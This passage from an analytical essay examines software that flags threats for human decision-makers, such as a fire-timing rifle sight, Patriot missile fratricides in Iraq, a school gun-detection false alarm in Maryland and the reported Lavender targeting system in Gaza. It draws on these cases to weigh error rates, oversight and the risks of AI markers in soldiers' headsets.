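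The number of programmes under oversight also fell, from 265 to 173, according to an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from two Democratic lawmakers, which the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) released. Besides the staff shortages, the military had cancelled some programmes and merged others, and officials had decided that some no longer needed oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

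SBMC may be especially at risk of missing realistic tests. The Army planned to develop it through the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for prototypes. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route, and its staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid realistic tests. But IVAS was on the same route in 2022 and still had a test with an approved plan. DOT&E has also said it will report on SBMC, which suggests it intends to follow the programme.

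The public may not be able to read what DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, reports. On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon withdrew 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports from open access, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now officially need a military access card. The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered information into a detailed picture of American weaknesses.

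This concern is reasonable for a large collection of reports, but it is a weak reason to hide the pages on IVAS, which already left out the performance figures and the electronic vulnerabilities. Most of what remained was information Congress and soldiers' families would want, such as how many people felt sick and whether the unit did better without the headset. The lawmakers also point out that the law requires a version of each annual report that can be distributed without restriction.

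POGO has posted copies of the withdrawn reports. On 17 August it found that the originals were still on the Pentagon's website for anyone with the direct addresses.

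## What happened with similar systems in use

There is no public count of wrong markers from the Army's trials. But soldiers, missile crews and school staff already use other systems in which software points out a possible threat and a person decides what to do. Four are similar enough to a headset to compare: a rifle sight that times the shot, a missile battery, a network of school cameras, and software that reportedly suggested people for Israel to bomb in Gaza.

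Cases like these can show how a software mistake reaches somebody with a weapon, but they seldom show how often this happens. An air force holds an inquiry when an ally shoots down one of its aircraft, but nobody investigates when a crew recognises a false alarm, and correct warnings rarely make the news. The known cases are therefore mostly failures, while manufacturers' brochures are biased towards successes.

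### A rifle sight that times the shot

The Israeli company Smart Shooter makes SMASH, a computerised sight that fits on an ordinary rifle. Of the systems armies have bought in quantity, it is the most similar to a helmet display, because it draws a box around something in the soldier's view.

Software searches the picture in the sight and draws a box around a target, as Wasserbly (2023) explained for Janes. The soldier locks on to the target with a switch near the front of the rifle. The rifle then fires only when the sight is aligned to hit, allowing for the target's movement. The mechanism that holds back the shot is in a replacement grip, according to Smart Shooter's *SMASH 2000 PLUS* (2022). The soldier can switch it off and fire normally, the Russian-language outlet RTVI reported in *Прицел с интеллектом*.

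The allowance for movement matters at long range. A rifle bullet takes about a quarter of a second to travel 200 metres, and in that time a man running across the street at four metres a second moves a metre. At a range of 20 metres, he moves less than 10 centimetres before the bullet arrives, so the sight's timing would help much less in the close fighting described earlier.

The soldier chooses the target, and SMASH helps him hit it. If he locks on to the resident with the broom, the sight makes the resident more likely to die. But he can look at the target before locking on, for as long as he dares to wait. He looks through the glass of the sight by day and at a low-light video screen at night.

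Holding back the shot also adds a short delay after the soldier decides to fire. An armed man could drop his rifle in that time, and the soldier would have to notice and release the trigger. The lock could also jump to another person. Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000* (2024) promises that the sight will follow a target "even through a crowd", but the brochure gives no figure for how often the lock jumps. When a headset's tracker jumps to a passing resident, it puts a marker on her, but the same error in a sight like this could time a bullet to hit her.

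A Pentagon counter-drone task force has given Smart Shooter a contract that allows orders of up to $150 million (Swagath, 2026, *Smart Shooter secures counter-UAS contract from JIATF-401*). The company signed contracts with the US Army, Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps within twelve months, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Smart Shooter secures $150m. contract for SMASH 2000LE counter-drone systems*. US marines trained with the sight at sea in 2026, and in December 2025 Australia gave the company a contract to evaluate it, RTVI reported. The company also lists Israel, Britain, Germany and other NATO members among its users, according to Sky News Arabia's *الجيش الأميركي يشتري نظاما إسرائيليا لمكافحة الدرونز*.

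These American contracts are mainly for shooting down small drones, which are much easier to identify than a fighter among residents. Few other things in the sky above a squad look like a drone, and locking onto a bird by mistake does little harm. But the soldier may still have to work out whose drone it is.

There is little independent evidence that SMASH works, even against drones. *Fire Control-Enabled Rifle Sight Tested by US Army* (Ball, 2020) reports that the US Army fired thousands of rounds with the sight at Aberdeen Proving Ground and recorded the results, but the Army does not appear to have published a hit rate. The company told Janes that a Pentagon counter-drone office chose the sight in June 2020 as the only weapon of its kind that a soldier on foot could use against drones. American forces have seen their own data and keep buying the sight, which is mild evidence that it helps,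 though they may also be buying it because they have few alternatives.

The brochures give maximum distances but not the share of shots that hit at those distances. The 2022 model weighed 1,185 grams, and the company claimed it could hit people or other ground targets at up to 300 metres by day and small drones at up to 200. Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000* (2026) describes a 740-gram sight with the same range against ground targets but only 100 metres against drones.

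There appears to be no independent public record of how often soldiers using the sight against people hit their targets, how often they shot the wrong person, or whether they fired fewer stray rounds. A sight that blocks badly aimed shots could plausibly reduce stray rounds, which would be a benefit in a street full of flats.

Newer versions can also connect to outside sensors and command systems, according to Sky News Arabia. If those systems can eventually place markers in the sight, the old or misplaced reports that cause problems in networked headsets would also appear in the sight, which times the shot.

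### Patriot crews in Iraq

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

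The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The software had classified the object from its flight path and other features. Its criteria were very broad because the developers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than on those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began descending towards its base.

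The crew had about a minute to decide. They could not see the aircraft. They sent it a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder, the device that answers these queries, had a fault. The most likely cause was a loss of power that the cockpit did not display, so the airmen did not know about it.

This check was weaker than it looked because the software had already counted the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile. When the crew also considered the aircraft's silence, they were using the same evidence twice.

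Other checks might have saved the Tornado. All the coalition's aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of nearby air traffic. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had seen this picture. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft too, because the software would have reclassified it as its path changed.

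According to the Ministry of Defence, the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and did not focus on teaching them to spot false alarms. The crew followed their rules of engagement for self-defence. The summary describes them as fully trained, while a US Central Command report cited by FlightGlobal calls them newly trained. Both descriptions could be true. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

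Less than two weeks later, on 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). US Central Command's investigation found that the system had misidentified his jet as an Iraqi ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew had left the battery in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. When an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, the battery fired, although on this account the people in charge thought they could still decide whether to fire.

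A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also found that the Patriot was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. The panel thought this approach suited heavy missile attacks, but there were none in the Iraq war.

The same review records the clearest benefit in any of these cases. Nine ballistic missiles, each capable of killing many people, threatened areas that Patriot batteries were defending. The batteries engaged all nine, and the panel counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

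It also includes a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong, which case reports usually lack. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for every Iraqi missile engaged. Two wrong shots in 41,000 flights is a tiny error rate, but there were only nine correct engagements, so nearly one engagement in five was a mistake. This is the same base-rate problem as in the invented district, with friendly aircraft in place of residents.

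A soldier in a doorway has a fraction of a second to decide whether to fire, compared with the Patriot crew's minute, but unlike the crew, he can look at his target. The closest parallel is with displays that mark friendly troops, where a teammate whose transmitter has failed without his knowledge could be misidentified, as the Tornado was.

The British remedies would apply fairly directly to helmet displays. The inquiry's reviewing officer wanted every aircraft to test its transponder with a controller after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. An army could have each soldier confirm that teammates can see his symbol before the squad moves, and have the headset warn him when it stops transmitting.

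### A snack packet at a Maryland school

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, a system that searches footage from about 9,500 school cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. Police pointed guns at him and handcuffed him, but found only an empty packet of Doritos.

The times in the table come mostly from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*. The confidence score and the dispatch time come from a lawsuit that Allen and three friends filed in November 2026, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

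| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Just before 7:04 p.m. | The software flags an object in Allen's hand with 90 percent confidence. Omnilert's own reviewers look at the image and approve the alert. |
| 7:04 p.m. | The alert goes to school and police staff. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police officer review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The school's principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct. |
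| 7:21 p.m. | The police send officers. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon. |

Two groups of reviewers checked the software's detection before the principal acted, and they disagreed. Omnilert's reviewers thought the object closely resembled a gun, but the county's reviewers decided within two minutes that there was no gun. An Omnilert spokesperson told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that the object still looked like a gun to most people, and blamed the lighting, the colours of the packet and the way Allen held it. Police later showed Allen the picture, and he said it looked like a bag of chips.

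The correction was quick and right, but it did not stop the police. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why, and The Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened hers from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text that cancelled the alert. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after police had told her that officers had cleared the school grounds.

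The students allege in their lawsuit that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, but school officials have said she did not know about it. The students also allege that the officers had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on these claims. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the search, which conflicts with the official timeline.

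The message also became more alarming as people passed it on. The software had flagged an object that might be a gun, but the officers came for a suspicious person with a weapon. In Taylor's experiment with police dispatchers, a false report of a gun more than doubled the share of officers who shot a man holding a phone. None of the officers at Kenwood fired. According to the lawsuit, one of them thanked the students for not running away, because running "would have been a real problem".

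The inspector general found no sign of racial bias in the alert and said the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen is Black, and his grandfather told The Banner that he still believed race had played a part. He questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students. One alert is not enough to show whether the software flags some groups more than others.

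Unlike most cases, this one comes with some figures on the system's wider record. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. On that basis, the lawsuit claims that more than 99 percent were false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. But an alert that didn't require a police call isn't necessarily a false positive, since software that spots a toy gun or an officer's pistol has arguably done its job.

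The students' lawyer says there are 12 false alarms a day across the county. With 9,500 cameras, that would be about one per camera every two years. The people who review the alerts would spend nearly all their time on false ones, even though each camera would seem extremely reliable.

Omnilert told the station that it designs the system to send anything that could be a firearm to people for review, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. This deliberately lenient threshold is reasonable only if a cancelled alert stays cancelled, as the company says it must.

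A lenient threshold does not prevent all misses. In January 2025 a student shot and killed another student in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, and the school's Omnilert system did not detect his handgun. According to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*, the company's chief executive said that the software had not failed to recognise the gun, because it was not visible to the cameras. An engineer needs to know the cause to fix the system, but either kind of miss can mislead someone who takes the lack of an alert to mean that nobody has a gun, as a soldier might with a room the display leaves unmarked.

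There is little evidence of benefits. Baltimore County Public Schools quoted a councilman as saying that county officials had reviewed examples in which the system supplied "valuable information that helped prevent bad outcomes", but the school system's statement does not describe any. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends alerts only to its security team. The team's director told The Banner that the district had had no false positives, but he also described contacting parents about children with toy weapons, so he may not count those alerts as false.

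Sending alerts to fewer people would probably have prevented the search at Kenwood. The inspector general recommended that the county review how many people receive the alerts, have all staff read them in the same app instead of as texts, and train school leaders and police twice a year. Investigators also warned that the school system loses control of an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

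Omnilert does almost the same recognition task as a headset that labels people "armed", although its cameras are fixed and the people in front of them are rarely hiding. The staff had far more time to pass on a correction than a squad would, but the police arrived seventeen minutes after the cancellation without having heard about it. A squad's network could delete a withdrawn marker from every display at once, but soldiers might already have told each other about it by radio. Somebody would then have to radio the correction too and make sure that everyone had heard it.

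### Lavender in Gaza

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke anonymously and said they had worked with AI targeting systems during the war in Gaza.

The software reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely the person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. An officer who received one of these names had a file on someone who might be at home asleep, rather than a view of a man with a rifle.

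One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, dozens of times a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The main check was that the target was male. The officers said the military approved this way of working about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent correct. The mistakes reportedly included police and civil defence workers, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a militant's former phone.

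If the sample's error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. Gaza had around 2.3 million people, so the false-alarm rate would be about 0.16 percent, roughly a twelfth of the rate assumed for the invented headset.

The 90 percent figure reportedly measured whether people in the sample had links to an armed group, which is a looser test than whether soldiers may attack them. It does not show that nine in ten strikes were lawful or hit the intended person. The officers also said that strikes often hit family homes, sometimes when the target was not there, and that commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilians to be killed in a strike on one junior militant.

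The Israeli military rejected this description. It told The Guardian, which published the officers' account at the same time, that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The denial and the officers' account conflict on what the software did. They conflict less on how people used it, because analysts could follow a rule to check every target and still spend only 20 seconds on each. Serving soldiers have good reasons to stay anonymous, but this prevents outsiders from judging what each of them was in a position to know. Six consistent accounts are much stronger evidence than one, but the 20 seconds is one officer's estimate of his own habits, and the 10 percent error rate comes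 from an unpublished internal check. The military could settle much of the dispute by releasing the sample used in that check and the approval logs.

Israel does not appear to have published figures showing that Lavender made strikes more accurate or spared civilians. Careful cross-referencing could bring such benefits by taking people off a list, but the officers described a system that mainly added names.

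Lavender has less in common with a helmet display than the other systems do. It used records instead of a camera, and its users were far from the target and in no danger from him. It more closely resembles the squad's request for artillery, where an officer elsewhere has to approve a target she cannot see.
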